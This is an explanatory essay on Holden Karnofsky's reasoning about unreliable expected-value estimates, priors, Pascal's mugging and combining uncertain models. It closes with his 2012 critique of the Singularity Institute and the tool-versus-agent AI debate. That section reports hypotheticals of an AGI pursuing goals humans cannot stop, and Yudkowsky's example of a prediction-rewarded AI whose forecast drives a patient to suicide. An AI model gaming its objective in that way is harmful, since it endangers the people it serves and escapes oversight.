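# Holden Karnofsky's "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty" and his change of mind on AI risk

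## The 2011 argument against taking expected-value estimates literally

*Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014) is an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, on how to act on an estimate of how much good something will do when the estimate is mostly guesswork. This matters to donors because some of the largest claims in philanthropy are about causes with the least evidence, such as the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction. In 2012 Karnofsky argued against funding the Singularity Institute, then the main organisation working on AI risk. By 2016 he was at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, calling AI risk an outstanding philanthropic opportunity and directing money to it. He may have abandoned his earlier reasoning about guesswork, or he may have applied it to new evidence.

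That reasoning goes back to GiveWell's 2011 blog post *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*, published three years before the essay. Karnofsky was responding to donors who thought GiveWell should quantify more, though other critics thought it already relied too heavily on what it could measure. These donors wanted to calculate the expected value of each option and give to whichever scored highest. The expected value of an action is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of saving 100 lives has an expected value of ten lives.

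Karnofsky called the donors' method the explicit expected-value approach, which ranks options by the calculated figure regardless of how reliable the calculation is. One of his examples was an argument made in 2010 by Will Crouch (now William MacAskill) of Giving What We Can, a group that promotes giving to highly effective charities. Crouch argued that donors could recommend the charity Deworm the World without knowing what its advocacy work achieved. About 74% of its money went to deworming programmes, which cost $3.40 per year of healthy life gained, according to a standard reference work. Even if the rest of the money did nothing, the cost would rise only to $4.60, which would still be excellent. Other donors went much further, holding that charities working to prevent sudden human extinction must be the best to support, because saving humanity is worth so much that "any imaginable probability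 of success" would put them ahead of everything else.

Karnofsky thought the explicit expected-value approach failed a test of common sense. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Under this approach, they should fund the research. The approach also gives charities no reason to be open about their results, since a charity that discloses nothing keeps the high theoretical estimate for its type of work.

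The extreme case is Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff makes an absurd choice look best. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues a story by Nick Bostrom in which Pascal meets a stranger in a dark alley and hands over his wallet because the stranger claims magical powers and promises him 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange. In Karnofsky's version, the stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm some number of people. However unlikely the threat, paying has the higher expected value if that number is large enough.

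### Priors and the restaurant example

Karnofsky illustrated this with a choice between two restaurants. A new one has 3 reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The new restaurant has the higher average, but most people would trust the older one more, because three reviews are weak evidence and most restaurants are not perfect.

A prior is what one believes about a quantity before seeing a given estimate of it, expressed as a spread of probabilities. A Bayesian adjustment moves the estimate towards the prior, and moves it further the less reliable the estimate is. The beer-ranking site BeerAdvocate did this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site-wide average of 3.66. Adding the same ten reviews to each restaurant lowers the new one to about 3.97 stars and the older one only to about 4.70. The ranking does not depend much on the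 choice of ten, since even one imaginary review puts the older restaurant ahead.

Beers are an easier case than charities. BeerAdvocate knew the average score on its site, but nobody knows how much good charities do per dollar on average, or even whether a deworming charity should be compared with other deworming charities, health charities or all giving. A cost-effectiveness estimate also doesn't come with a count of reviews, so Karnofsky needed a formula based on the size of the likely error instead.

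### The formula

He asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to work it out. Suppose that the prior follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The estimate is m, and its error follows another bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation s. The adjusted mean is then

(μ/σ² + m/s²) ÷ (1/σ² + 1/s²)

This is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by its inverse variance (one divided by the square of its standard deviation). Halving an estimate's standard deviation quadruples its weight.

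By Bayes' rule, the adjusted probability of any true value t is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of getting the estimate m if t were the true value. Those two factors are proportional to exp(−(t−μ)²/2σ²) and exp(−(m−t)²/2s²). Multiplying them adds the exponents, and the sum is again quadratic in t, so the result is a third bell curve, with mean M and variance V. Matching the terms in t² gives 1/V = 1/σ² + 1/s², and matching the terms in t gives M/V = μ/σ² + m/s². Dividing the second equation by the first gives the formula.

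Amodei's note for GiveWell illustrates the argument with men's heights, taking a mean of 69 inches and a standard deviation of 3. A very bad measuring method, with an error of 30 inches, puts Allan at 100 inches and Bob at 20. The adjusted heights are 69.3 and 68.5, which reduces a fivefold difference to about one per cent. Amodei concluded that a dependable factor of two can outweigh a measured tenfold difference in cost-effectiveness.

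His derivation used the logarithms of cost-effectiveness, which turn errors that multiply an estimate into errors that add to it. A reader, Guy Srinivasan, found a mistake in this step. If the logarithm of the error averages zero, the error factor has a median of one but a mean above one. Srinivasan redid the calculation with the mean set to one and found that rough measurements still rarely supported large adjusted values.

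### What happens to extravagant claims

Karnofsky's examples used a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where 0 is the value of an average action. An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 is as reliable as the prior, so the adjusted value is 5, halfway between 0 and 10.

Karnofsky supposed that the estimate behind the mugger's claim was so rough that the right figure could easily be zero or twice as large, so a claim of X has an error of X. Putting these into the formula gives (1/X) ÷ (1 + 1/X²), or X/(X²+1). The adjusted estimate is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. Beyond a certain point, threatening more people weakens the case for paying the mugger. Karnofsky found this intuitive, since he would take a threat to harm one person more seriously than a threat to harm an astronomical number.

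The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the error grows in step with the claim. If the error stays at 10 whatever the claim, the adjusted value is X/101, which rises without limit as X grows. The second is that the probabilities follow a bell curve. Suppose instead that the estimate has a 0.01% chance of being exactly right, and that the true value is otherwise zero. The expected value is then 0.0001X, so a larger claim always makes a stronger case.

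| Claim X | Error equal to X | Error fixed at 10 | 0.01% chance of exactly X, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 9,901 | 100 |

Karnofsky quoted this last line of reasoning as the standard defence of the explicit approach, in which people grant that their analysis is 99.99% likely to be wrong and still get a huge number. He thought the discount only looked cautious, because it wasn't based on how weak the estimate was or how far it lay from the prior. The two calculations assign different probabilities to the large value. Under his prior, a true value of 10 is about 10²² times less likely than a true value of 0. An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 favours the larger value by a factor of only 1.65, so it barely changes those odds. The 0.01% calculation keeps the probability fixed however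 large the claimed value becomes. Bayes' rule doesn't imply either assumption or determine which one suits a given case.

Readers challenged this when Karnofsky cross-posted the piece on the forum Less Wrong as *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*. One pointed out that a mugging has only two possible outcomes, zero with nearly all the probability and X with very little, which looks nothing like a bell curve. Another argued that the result depended mostly on symmetry, because the model makes a vast harm almost as likely as a vast benefit and the two nearly cancel. If Warren Buffett offered a free hand of poker with a billion-dollar prize, it would be odd to ask to play for $100 instead.

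Symmetry is only part of the explanation. If the prior keeps just the positive half of the bell curve, so that no action does harm, the adjusted value of a very large claim approaches about 0.8 instead of zero. It still never becomes large, because the prior gives large values almost no probability.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, objected to the simpler example, in which an estimate of 10 with an error of 1 becomes 5. The prior and the evidence barely overlap in that example. If the prior were right, an estimate that high would occur about once in a trillion tries, so anyone who saw one should doubt the prior before averaging the two. The objection is strong, but it does not apply to the mugging example, where the error is 10 and an estimate of 10 is therefore unsurprising.

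### The exchange with Toby Ord

Toby Ord, a philosopher and the founder of Giving What We Can, replied on GiveWell's blog that he agreed with most of the post. He said that someone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect a lower score on the next, and that his group already made such corrections informally. Karnofsky doubted that they agreed so closely. He cited the deworming argument and a paper of Ord's that accounted for possible flaws in its reasoning by assuming a 90% chance of being wrong. The post had criticised this kind of flat discount.

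Ord answered that the paper was consistent with Bayesian probability and simply did not use a normal or log-normal prior (a log-normal quantity is one whose logarithm follows a bell curve). He wrote that the adjustment should fit the distribution, and that the right distribution for Pascal's mugging is not log-normal. Even health programmes in poor countries fit a log-normal distribution only roughly. Some do net harm, which it cannot represent, and some save so much money that their cost-effectiveness is effectively unlimited.

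Karnofsky replied that the normal and log-normal shapes were more reasonable for such cases than Ord thought, and that most of his argument did not depend on them. On Less Wrong he explained that the shapes were reasonable because his distributions described the expected value of an action and the error in one's estimate of it, not the outcome. Although a catastrophe either happens or does not, a donor's estimate of how much a donation changes the odds can be wrong by any amount. He added that a well-understood either-or risk calls for a smaller adjustment than a poorly understood one.

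This answers the complaint that a mugging has only two outcomes, but not Ord's objection to assuming that errors about very large stakes follow a bell curve.

Ord had also complained that the post conflated whether to maximise expected value with how to calculate it. Karnofsky replied that he did try to maximise the expected good his giving did and considered himself risk-neutral, meaning that he would not accept a lower average result in return for more certainty. He was most confident that nobody should take an unadjusted estimate literally. He held less firmly that explicit estimates are untrustworthy in general, because a formal adjustment is rarely feasible in charity and a well-informed intuition often does better. None of the many published estimates he had examined included such an adjustment.

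### The November follow-up

In November 2011 Karnofsky extended the model in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* to show the effect of further evidence. With a single rough estimate X whose error equals its size, the adjusted value peaks at 0.5, when X is 1, and falls as X grows further. If K independent, equally rough estimates agree on X, averaging them cuts the error to X/√K, and the adjusted value becomes KX/(X²+K). This peaks at √K/2, when X = √K, so four estimates double the highest attainable value to 1, and a hundred raise it to 5.

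Karnofsky concluded that when information is poor, a donor gains more from improving it than from looking for a higher estimate. Few estimates are truly independent, because formal calculations tend to share data and simplifications. He therefore recommended checking a charity's claims from many angles and preferring charities with reasonably high estimates and robust evidence, meaning evidence whose conclusion is likely to survive further inquiry. The 2014 essay extended the same weighting to several models of the world at once.

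Readers again criticized the assumption that error grows with the estimate. Ord doubted that it should grow so fast and suggested the square root of X as one alternative. With that change the adjusted value becomes X/(X+1), which approaches 1 as X grows and never falls. Ron Noble, another reader, found it strange that being more optimistic about a charity should require giving more weight to the possibility that it is the worst ever. Karnofsky defended the assumption from experience, saying that if a calculation for bed nets had come out at $0.0001 per life saved, he would have suspected a mistake at once.

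The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity spending in rich ones, a gap that someone with a normal prior could practically never believe. Karnofsky also agreed that nobody should hold such a prior about lives saved, and relied on the log-normal prior instead. He wrote that the crucial question was whether the prior probability of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. He thought his conclusions would hold for any reasonable prior that met this condition, but said he had not proved it. He was right about any prior with a finite average, provided that errors grow in proportion to the claim. As the claim grows, the estimate becomes equally compatible with every ordinary value, so the adjusted figure approaches the prior's average.

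## How the 2014 essay combines uncertain models

Karnofsky published *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* in June 2014 as the technical companion to GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, a blog post about two ways of making decisions. Someone using sequence thinking builds one model of the world, makes a best guess at each step and accepts the conclusion. Someone using cluster thinking weighs the conclusions from several perspectives, limiting the influence of the uncertain ones.

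Karnofsky compared a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one whose research aims to improve the odds of space colonisation. His sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar, then discounts for doubts. He halves the vaccine estimate twice. He cuts the space estimate by 95% because the calculation is speculative, then by 75% for doubts about competence, 80% because experts favour the vaccine charity, and another 95% because charities like the vaccine one have a better track record. This divides the space estimate by 8,000 and the vaccine estimate by 4, so the space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's. Guesses about the value of colonising space can easily produce a gap that large. His cluster thinker treats the space estimate as one weak point in that charity's favour and chooses the vaccines, because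 expert opinion, track record and the quality of the organisation all favour them.

Karnofsky thought sequence thinking was better for finding new ideas and cluster thinking for choosing between options. He noted that successful forecasters usually combine several models and don't let the most extreme one dominate. This is good evidence for averaging forecasts, but weaker evidence for limiting how much high stakes can count, because someone could average many forecasts of a rare disaster and still decide what to do based on the enormous harm it would cause. In the essay, he tried to derive such a limit formally.

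### Two bets worth $50

The essay opens with two bets. One pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, so its expected value is $50. The other pays $100 if a business goes public, but the investor knows very little about it. The investor guesses a 60% chance and lowers it to 50% to be cautious, so the expected value is also $50.

The usual method treats these bets as equal. Karnofsky thought the business was a less reliable bet even after the cautious adjustment, because the reasoning behind the 50% could easily be wrong or incomplete. This kind of doubt is model uncertainty, unlike the well-understood chance in a coin flip.

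Ignoring the difference is most harmful when the probabilities are tiny. Suppose a donation might save the equivalent of 10⁵⁰ future lives, and the donor has no idea how likely that is. The donor may feel that any probability below one in a million would be overconfident. But 10⁵⁰ times one in a million is 10⁴⁴ expected lives, which makes the donation overwhelmingly valuable. Karnofsky objected that the donor has gone from being confused about a probability to being certain of a surprising conclusion.

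The odds people would accept in a bet don't always match their true probability, though they often use those odds to find it. Karnofsky imagined betting on whether a flying spaghetti monster was behind his head. He would hesitate to offer million-to-one odds on almost anything because he could lose so much, but that doesn't make the chance of a monster one in a million. Giving every claim a probability of at least one in a million also breaks the rules of probability. The probabilities of two million mutually exclusive claims would then add up to at least two, when the total can't exceed one.

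Karnofsky wanted to ask how far the expected value might move if the reasoning behind it improved. He also rejected pushing uncertain probabilities towards zero, which some readers thought he was proposing.

### The formula for several models

Karnofsky assumed that a person has several models, where a model is any way of getting from a proposed action to an estimate of its value. One might be an explicit calculation, another the person's own track record, and another a prior. He used five symbols:

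- mᵢ is one of the models, numbered from 1 to n.
- eᵢ is the expected value that the model currently gives for the action.
- fᵢ is the expected value it would give after someone fixed its flaws and added what it left out. Nobody knows fᵢ, but on average it equals eᵢ.
- Fᵢ is the probability distribution over fᵢ, meaning the answers an improved model might give and how likely each one is.
- uᵢ is the standard deviation of Fᵢ, which measures the model's uncertainty.

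If every Fᵢ is a bell curve and the models' errors are unrelated, the combined estimate is

(e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂² + … + eₙ/uₙ²) ÷ (1/u₁² + 1/u₂² + … + 1/uₙ²)

This extends the 2011 formula, which combined a single estimate with a single prior, to any number of models.

The formula gives the two bets different values. Suppose the investor has a poor record, and a second model based on that record values any such bet at $0, with an error of $20. If the coin calculation has an error of $1, the combined estimate for the coin is $49.88. If the business calculation has an error of $100, the combined estimate for the business is $1.92. Karnofsky described a similar case without numbers, in which he would take the coin bet and perhaps decline the business.

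The same idea applies to curves of other shapes. One way to combine two distributions is to multiply their heights at every point, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. If one curve is almost flat, it multiplies every height of the other by nearly the same number. Rescaling cancels this out, so the other curve hardly changes, wherever the flat one is centered.

Karnofsky applied this to the claim about 10⁵⁰ lives. He supposed that the donor's uncertainty was spread roughly evenly over every order of magnitude up to 10⁴⁹ lives. Combining that with a model of ordinary donations should give a result very close to the ordinary model. The donor can then conclude that this donation is probably not extraordinary, even without knowing how much good an average donation does.

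Karnofsky handled Pascal's mugging in the same way. He wanted to be someone who would pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N was, but who would refuse the same offer from a stranger in the street. The difference is that the stranger's claim comes with a nearly flat distribution. A limit on how much an outcome can be worth does not explain the difference, because the outcome is the same in both cases.

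Karnofsky adjusted expected values because most outside evidence is about whether an action is a good idea and gives little information about the probability of any one outcome. For example, someone who can buy Apple shares at half their market price can be confident of a good deal without knowing how likely the shares are to reach any particular price. He also thought that asking someone for betting odds elicits what one model implies, and that a person's overall probability might be harder to work out than their overall expected value.

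As in 2011, Karnofsky's distributions described expected values, not outcomes. He thought each of a naive investor's 100 investments had a negative expected value, but that several might still make enormous gains. Extraordinary outcomes can therefore be fairly common even under a prior against extraordinary expected values.

GiveWell later took a different approach in its own work. It told critics in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it mostly dealt with the problem by sceptically adjusting the key inputs to its models. This is easier in practice because researchers can check an input against other data but can't observe uᵢ.

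### The startup example

Karnofsky showed how the method might work in *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"* (2014). Jacob Steinhardt designed the distributions and did the calculations. In the example, Alice is deciding whether to invest $1,000 in her friend Bob's plan for a new smartphone operating system. Bob is selling 10% of the company for $10,000, so she would own 1%. She has three models.

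Her jackpot model assumes that the company would be worth $20 billion if it succeeded. Her best guess at the chance of success is 1 in 10,000, which makes her share worth $20,000 after five years. But she has almost no idea what the chance is, and could imagine anything from less than 1 in 10 million to 10%. Steinhardt represented this uncertainty with a lognormal distribution centred at $20,000, with about two-thirds of its probability between $20 and $20 million.

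Her investor model uses the record of people who back young companies with as little involvement as she plans to have. They make about 1.3 times their money over three and a half years. At that rate, she would have $1,454 after five. Her friends model gives $500, based on the opinions of Charlie, who advises against investing, and Dana, who expects her to lose half. She thinks either figure could be ten times too high or too low.

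Steinhardt took the geometric mean of the three distributions by multiplying their heights at each value and taking the cube root. The combined median was $960. It depended much more on how robust the jackpot model's estimate was than on how large it was. When he raised the estimate to $10⁵⁰ and made it far more uncertain, the median fell to $896. When he instead made Alice 80% confident that the jackpot model's value was at least $10,000, the median rose to $6,569.

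A rough calculation by hand gives the same pattern. It replaces all three curves with lognormal ones, with a spread of three powers of ten for the jackpot model and one for each of the others. The jackpot model then has 1/19 of the total weight, and the combined median is about $1,007, compared with $853 without that model. Raising the jackpot model's centre to $10⁵⁰ while keeping $20 one standard deviation below it lowers the combined median to $872, so the wildly optimistic model has almost no influence. The robust version gives about $10,500, which is higher than Steinhardt's figure but supports the same conclusion.

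### Medians and expected values

In the comments on the GiveWell post, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that the example gave medians and called them expected values. An expected value is a mean, which can be very different from the median in a fat-tailed distribution, where extreme values are far more likely than in a bell curve.

The jackpot model is an extreme case. The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by exp(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Here the median is $20,000 and s is ln(1,000), or about 6.91. The mean is therefore about $460 trillion, when it should be $20,000 by the essay's definition of Fᵢ.

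Karnofsky replied that he and Steinhardt had known about this but had not mentioned it. They chose very fat tails so that nobody could say the result depended on thin ones. Cotton-Barratt thought the omission was indefensible because it gave readers an illusion of understanding. Karnofsky amended the essay on 18 July to explain that it used medians because the fat tails produced unrealistically high means. He posted both sets of figures in the comments six days later.

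| Distribution | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Jackpot model | $22,545 | about $156 billion |
| Investor model | $1,456 | $2,463 |
| Friends model | $512 | $2,495 |
| All three combined | $961 | $5,289 |
| Combined, with a wildly optimistic and uncertain jackpot model | $896 | $5,310 |
| Combined, with a robust jackpot model | $6,569 | $11,674 |

The $156 billion is far below the theoretical mean, probably because the computer calculation cut off the extreme end of the distribution. The wildly optimistic model raised the combined mean by only $21. Cotton-Barratt thought the figures showed that it had more than doubled the mean, apparently because he confused the two alternatives, which Karnofsky had listed in the opposite order from the worked example. Karnofsky answered in August that, on either measure, wild optimism had little effect and robustness had a large one.

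That is true of these figures, but using means instead of medians reverses Alice's decision. The investment costs $1,000 and has a median value of $961 but an expected value of $5,289. Karnofsky had said in 2011 that he tried to maximise expected value, and by that standard Alice should invest. She should do so even if she uses only the friends model, although neither friend favoured the investment.

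The pattern is also less general than Karnofsky suggested. With the lognormal curves from the hand calculation, the combined mean is about $43,600. It falls to about $23,600 when the jackpot model becomes robust, because a narrower jackpot curve removes very large values from the combined distribution. With these curves, better evidence for the jackpot raises the median but lowers the mean.

### The trouble with the geometric mean

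Karnofsky used the geometric mean because someone who learns something new should get the same answer whether they update each model before combining them or combine them first and then update. If all three models take in the same information, multiplying them together counts it three times, and the cube root corrects for this.

Statisticians call a rule with this property externally Bayesian. *Combining Evidence* (2022) credits Genest with showing in 1984 that only the geometric mean has this property, but argues that the geometric mean's other properties make it unsuitable for combining evidence. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that one could also get consistent answers by giving each model a probability of being correct and updating those probabilities too.

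He also found that the geometric mean undermined the claim that a nearly flat distribution has almost no effect. With this method, combining a distribution with a flat one takes the square root of its height at each point, which makes its tails fatter. Steinhardt agreed. He and Karnofsky had originally multiplied the distributions and forgot to change the paragraph containing that claim when they switched methods.

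Taking the geometric mean of two bell curves instead of multiplying them widens the result but leaves its mean unchanged. With fat tails, it can greatly inflate the mean, as the example of 10⁵⁰ lives shows. Suppose that the probability density for an ordinary donation falls as 1/x² above a value of 1. The donor's distribution is even across powers of ten up to 10⁴⁹, so its density falls as 1/x. Multiplying the two gives a mean of 2, while taking their geometric mean gives a median of 4 and a mean of about 3 × 10²⁴. The extravagant claim barely affects the median but still dominates the expected value. Karnofsky accepted that the geometric mean could fail in some cases, though he thought it kept most of the properties he wanted.

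Cotton-Barratt also objected that adding a slight variation of an existing model could change the answer a lot while adding very little information. Karnofsky agreed that his simple formula exaggerated the benefit of each extra model, and suggested keeping track of how the models' errors were related.

Another reader, Colin Rust, supplied a formula for models with correlated errors in October. Let V be the matrix of the models' variances and covariances, W its inverse, and eⱼ the estimate from model j. The combined estimate is the sum of every Wᵢⱼeⱼ divided by the sum of every Wᵢⱼ. Suppose two models give 10 and another gives 0, all with a standard deviation of 1. The original formula gives 6.7. If the errors of the first two models have a correlation of 0.9, Rust's formula gives 5.1, close to the 5 that results from counting those two as one model. Karnofsky amended the essay on 10 October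 to say that the original formula assumed uncorrelated distributions, and referred readers to Rust's version.

### Models that disagree

Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, tested the formula with two confident models. One gives a value of 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10, and the other gives 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100. The combined estimate is

(1,000/10² + 10,000/100²) ÷ (1/10² + 1/100²) = 11 ÷ 0.0101 ≈ 1,089

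The lower estimate gets 99% of the weight. Beckstead thought the higher one should dominate, because it makes a value above 1,000 almost certain. If the two uncertainties were swapped, the answer would rise to about 9,911, and he saw no justification for such a large difference.

Karnofsky found 1,089 reasonable because the model with the lower estimate had a much narrower distribution. He thought the answer seemed wrong only because the two distributions hardly overlapped. But that lack of overlap is a good reason to distrust the answer, as Yudkowsky had argued about the 2011 example. The estimates are about 90 standard deviations apart, yet multiplying the distributions gives an answer with an uncertainty of only 10. Cotton-Barratt thought that when two models with narrow distributions differ this much, one of them is probably badly wrong and the truth is unlikely to lie between them.

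Beckstead asked why Karnofsky had not given each model a probability of being right, which at even odds would give 5,500. Karnofsky agreed that this would be the correct method if only one of the models could be true, but said that his were overlapping ways of looking at the same problem. That describes Alice's models well, but it does not justify the answer in Beckstead's case. Beckstead and Cotton-Barratt both suggested re-examining models that seriously disagree, and Karnofsky agreed that this was often useful.

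### Whether the method ignores scale

Robert Wiblin, another commenter, worried that cluster thinking would miss the most important opportunities. He imagined comparing a charity that promotes space colonisation with one that helps people now, at a time when everyone believes nothing exists beyond the solar system. The space charity gets five out of five for potential impact but loses overall. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than they thought. The space charity already has the top score for impact, so the decision stays the same.

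The formal method can shrink the effect of scale almost as much as a maximum score would, though it doesn't set one. In the hand calculation for Alice, multiplying the jackpot model's estimate by 10²² without changing its spread in powers of ten raises the combined median only about 14-fold. With bell curves, a larger estimate can even lose influence, as the mugger's claim did in the 2011 model. This is odd in Wiblin's example, where the size of the universe would be a well-established fact but would count for so little because another part of the calculation is a guess.

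Karnofsky replied that ignoring the discovery could be rational, depending on the details. He answered a similar concern from Beckstead by saying that uncertainty should limit an argument's influence but that importance still counted. A moderately certain argument could matter a lot if the stakes were high, while an extremely uncertain one could matter only a little.

Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking improved the median outcome but lowered the average, because its rare failures would come when the most was at stake. Karnofsky disagreed and referred him to the essay, though its worked example was about medians. He added that, as a practical matter, some people should use sequence thinking to explore causes that seem enormously important and try to strengthen the case for them. Cluster thinking could then give those causes more weight as the evidence improved.

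## Whether the argument rules out funding work on AI risk

In May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on Less Wrong, explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. He took the institute's subject seriously. In a blog post, GiveWell (2010) had already described the risks and benefits of AI as enormous and called it a shame that many people laughed at the topic, but it doubted that the institute was a good use of donations.

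The institute thought that within 20 to 100 years someone might build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. The AGI would pursue some goal, and humans would be unable to stop it. The institute therefore wanted to work out in advance how to give an AGI a goal compatible with what humans want. It called an AGI with such a goal "Friendly".

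The first of Karnofsky's three main objections was that even a "Friendly" AGI would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% even if the institute had a proof that its design was safe and 100 of the world's most capable people had checked it. He reasoned that the proof might use the wrong definition of safety or the AGI might misunderstand the world, and nobody could test the plan before relying on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those experts would miss something. Karnofsky had admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90% figure.

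Karnofsky also objected that the institute's scenario was too specific. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless, perhaps because more limited AI would transform the world first. He had discussed the institute's work by phone a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn thought the institute's most important contribution was pointing out the problem. Karnofsky compared some of its work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet.

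Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, answered that the case for its work did not depend on a sudden jump to AGI. He argued that machines would eventually do most work because they are easy to copy and improve. They would not necessarily do what people wanted, he said, but research could improve the odds of a good outcome. He wanted a team that would keep judging which research was likely to stay useful as the technology changed.

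If the institute's theory has just under a 10% chance of being relevant and just under a 10% chance of working, the combined chance of success is nearly 1%, which would be a large chance of preventing human extinction. But both figures are Karnofsky's upper limits, and the chance that one donation makes the difference is much smaller. He also thought that any effect the work had would probably be harmful, because of his remaining objection.

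### Tool AI and agent AI

Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called this kind of software a tool. Tools and agents both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. A tool then explains that action and its likely consequences to the user, while an agent carries it out.

Karnofsky thought almost all existing software could run as a tool and that an AGI probably could too. People could then use a tool AGI to experiment and work out how to build a safe agent. He thought the institute was making catastrophe more likely by assuming that an AGI had to be an agent. Some people told him that developers would build agents anyway to gain power before their rivals. He answered that developers this reckless would also ignore a theory of Friendliness, so it would be better to work on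 stopping them.

Yudkowsky replied that showing someone a plan only sounds simple in English. An AGI could not check every possible action, so its designers would have to understand the shortcuts it used to find good ones. Users would also have to trust plans they could not verify, such as a DNA sequence that supposedly produces a cancer-curing protein. Rewarding the system for accurate predictions could also go wrong. In one reader's example, which Yudkowsky used, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI answers that he will certainly die soon. The patient then kills himself, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

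Yudkowsky concluded that tools and agents would need the same safety specialists. He also disputed that software naturally develops as a tool, since cars adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs place orders without human approval. These are good reasons to doubt that a tool AGI would be safe by default, but they don't show that it would be as dangerous as an agent. Yudkowsky himself did not entirely deny a difference. A prior about charities can't settle this disagreement, because it was about how AI systems work.

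### Doubts about the organisation

Karnofsky also doubted that the institute was competent to achieve its goals. It had few impressive endorsements, rarely tested itself against objective standards, and seemed to believe without good evidence that its staff and supporters were unusually rational. They spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training, and little on AI. In 2009, someone stole $118,803 from the institute, 22% of its budget for the year.

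Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, conceded that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing. Karnofsky counted this admission in the institute's favour. Muehlhauser also described recent improvements, such as having several people check the bank accounts. He said that when he phoned the institute's advisers after his appointment, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

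They still disagreed about the standard to apply. Muehlhauser argued that AI was the most important existential risk (a risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss) and that the institute compared well with the few other groups working on that risk. Karnofsky compared the institute with every charity seeking donations, and he did not accept that reducing existential risk should outweigh all other considerations for a donor.

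### Tiny probabilities

Supporters often told Karnofsky that the institute deserved money even if its arguments were weak and its staff unimpressive, because the stakes were high enough to justify a donation with only a tiny chance of success. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging and referred readers to his two posts from 2011.

The institute's leaders rejected the argument too. Yudkowsky, who had coined the term "Pascal's mugging", argued that if a project has only a tiny chance of affecting humanity's future, there should be another with equally high stakes and a better chance. Muehlhauser wrote that the institute did not think the chance of a large impact was tiny.

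The 2011 argument therefore counted more against some of the institute's supporters than against the institute, and it played a small part in Karnofsky's case. He wrote that if the only doubts had been the familiar ones, such as how soon AGI would arrive and how powerful it would be, he would have found the institute's scenario likely enough to justify investment. He called reducing the risk of global catastrophes a fairly promising cause and planned to investigate it. He suggested that donors committed to the cause could meanwhile put money in a fund reserved for future grants, which would give the institute a reason to improve.

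### How sceptical the prior has to be

Muehlhauser had promised a fuller reply to the 2011 posts. Steven Kaas wrote it in 2013 with funding from the institute, which had by then renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Kaas accepted that an unreliable estimate should move towards the prior, but warned against making the same correction twice. If the people who produced an estimate had already allowed for how rare highly effective charities are, a donor who adjusted it again would be too pessimistic.

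His main argument was about which prior to use. He gave the example of a donor considering a charity that hopes to invent a new kind of device. The device is probably either impossible (a return of 0) or modestly useful (a return of 1), but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it is extremely useful (a return of 100).

The donor then commissions an analysis, and the resulting estimate is a return of 100. Half the time, the analysis gives the true return, and otherwise it gives one of the three values at random. The chance of an estimate of 100 is therefore 2/3 if the true return is 100 (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3), and 1/6 if it isn't. The estimate multiplies the odds that the true return is 100 by four.

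| True return | Probability before | Contribution to expected value | Probability after | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.99% | 0 | 49.975% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 49.985% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.040% | 0.04 |
| Total | 100% | 0.51 | 100% | 0.54 |

The report of 100 raises the expected value only from 0.51 to 0.54, which is a simple example of Karnofsky's effect. The effect depends on the numbers, though. If the highest return were 100,000 and still had a 1 in 10,000 chance, it would add 10 to the expected value before the analysis and about 40 afterwards, far more than the modest return adds.

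Kaas argued that Karnofsky's models worked only because their priors made very high returns almost impossible. To see how sceptical a prior would have to be in practice, he treated each estimate of a charity's value as either correct or worthless. Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, had estimated that AI-risk research saved about eight existing lives per dollar. International aid saved about one life per $1,000. On these figures, research would save more existing lives unless Salamon's estimate had less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct.

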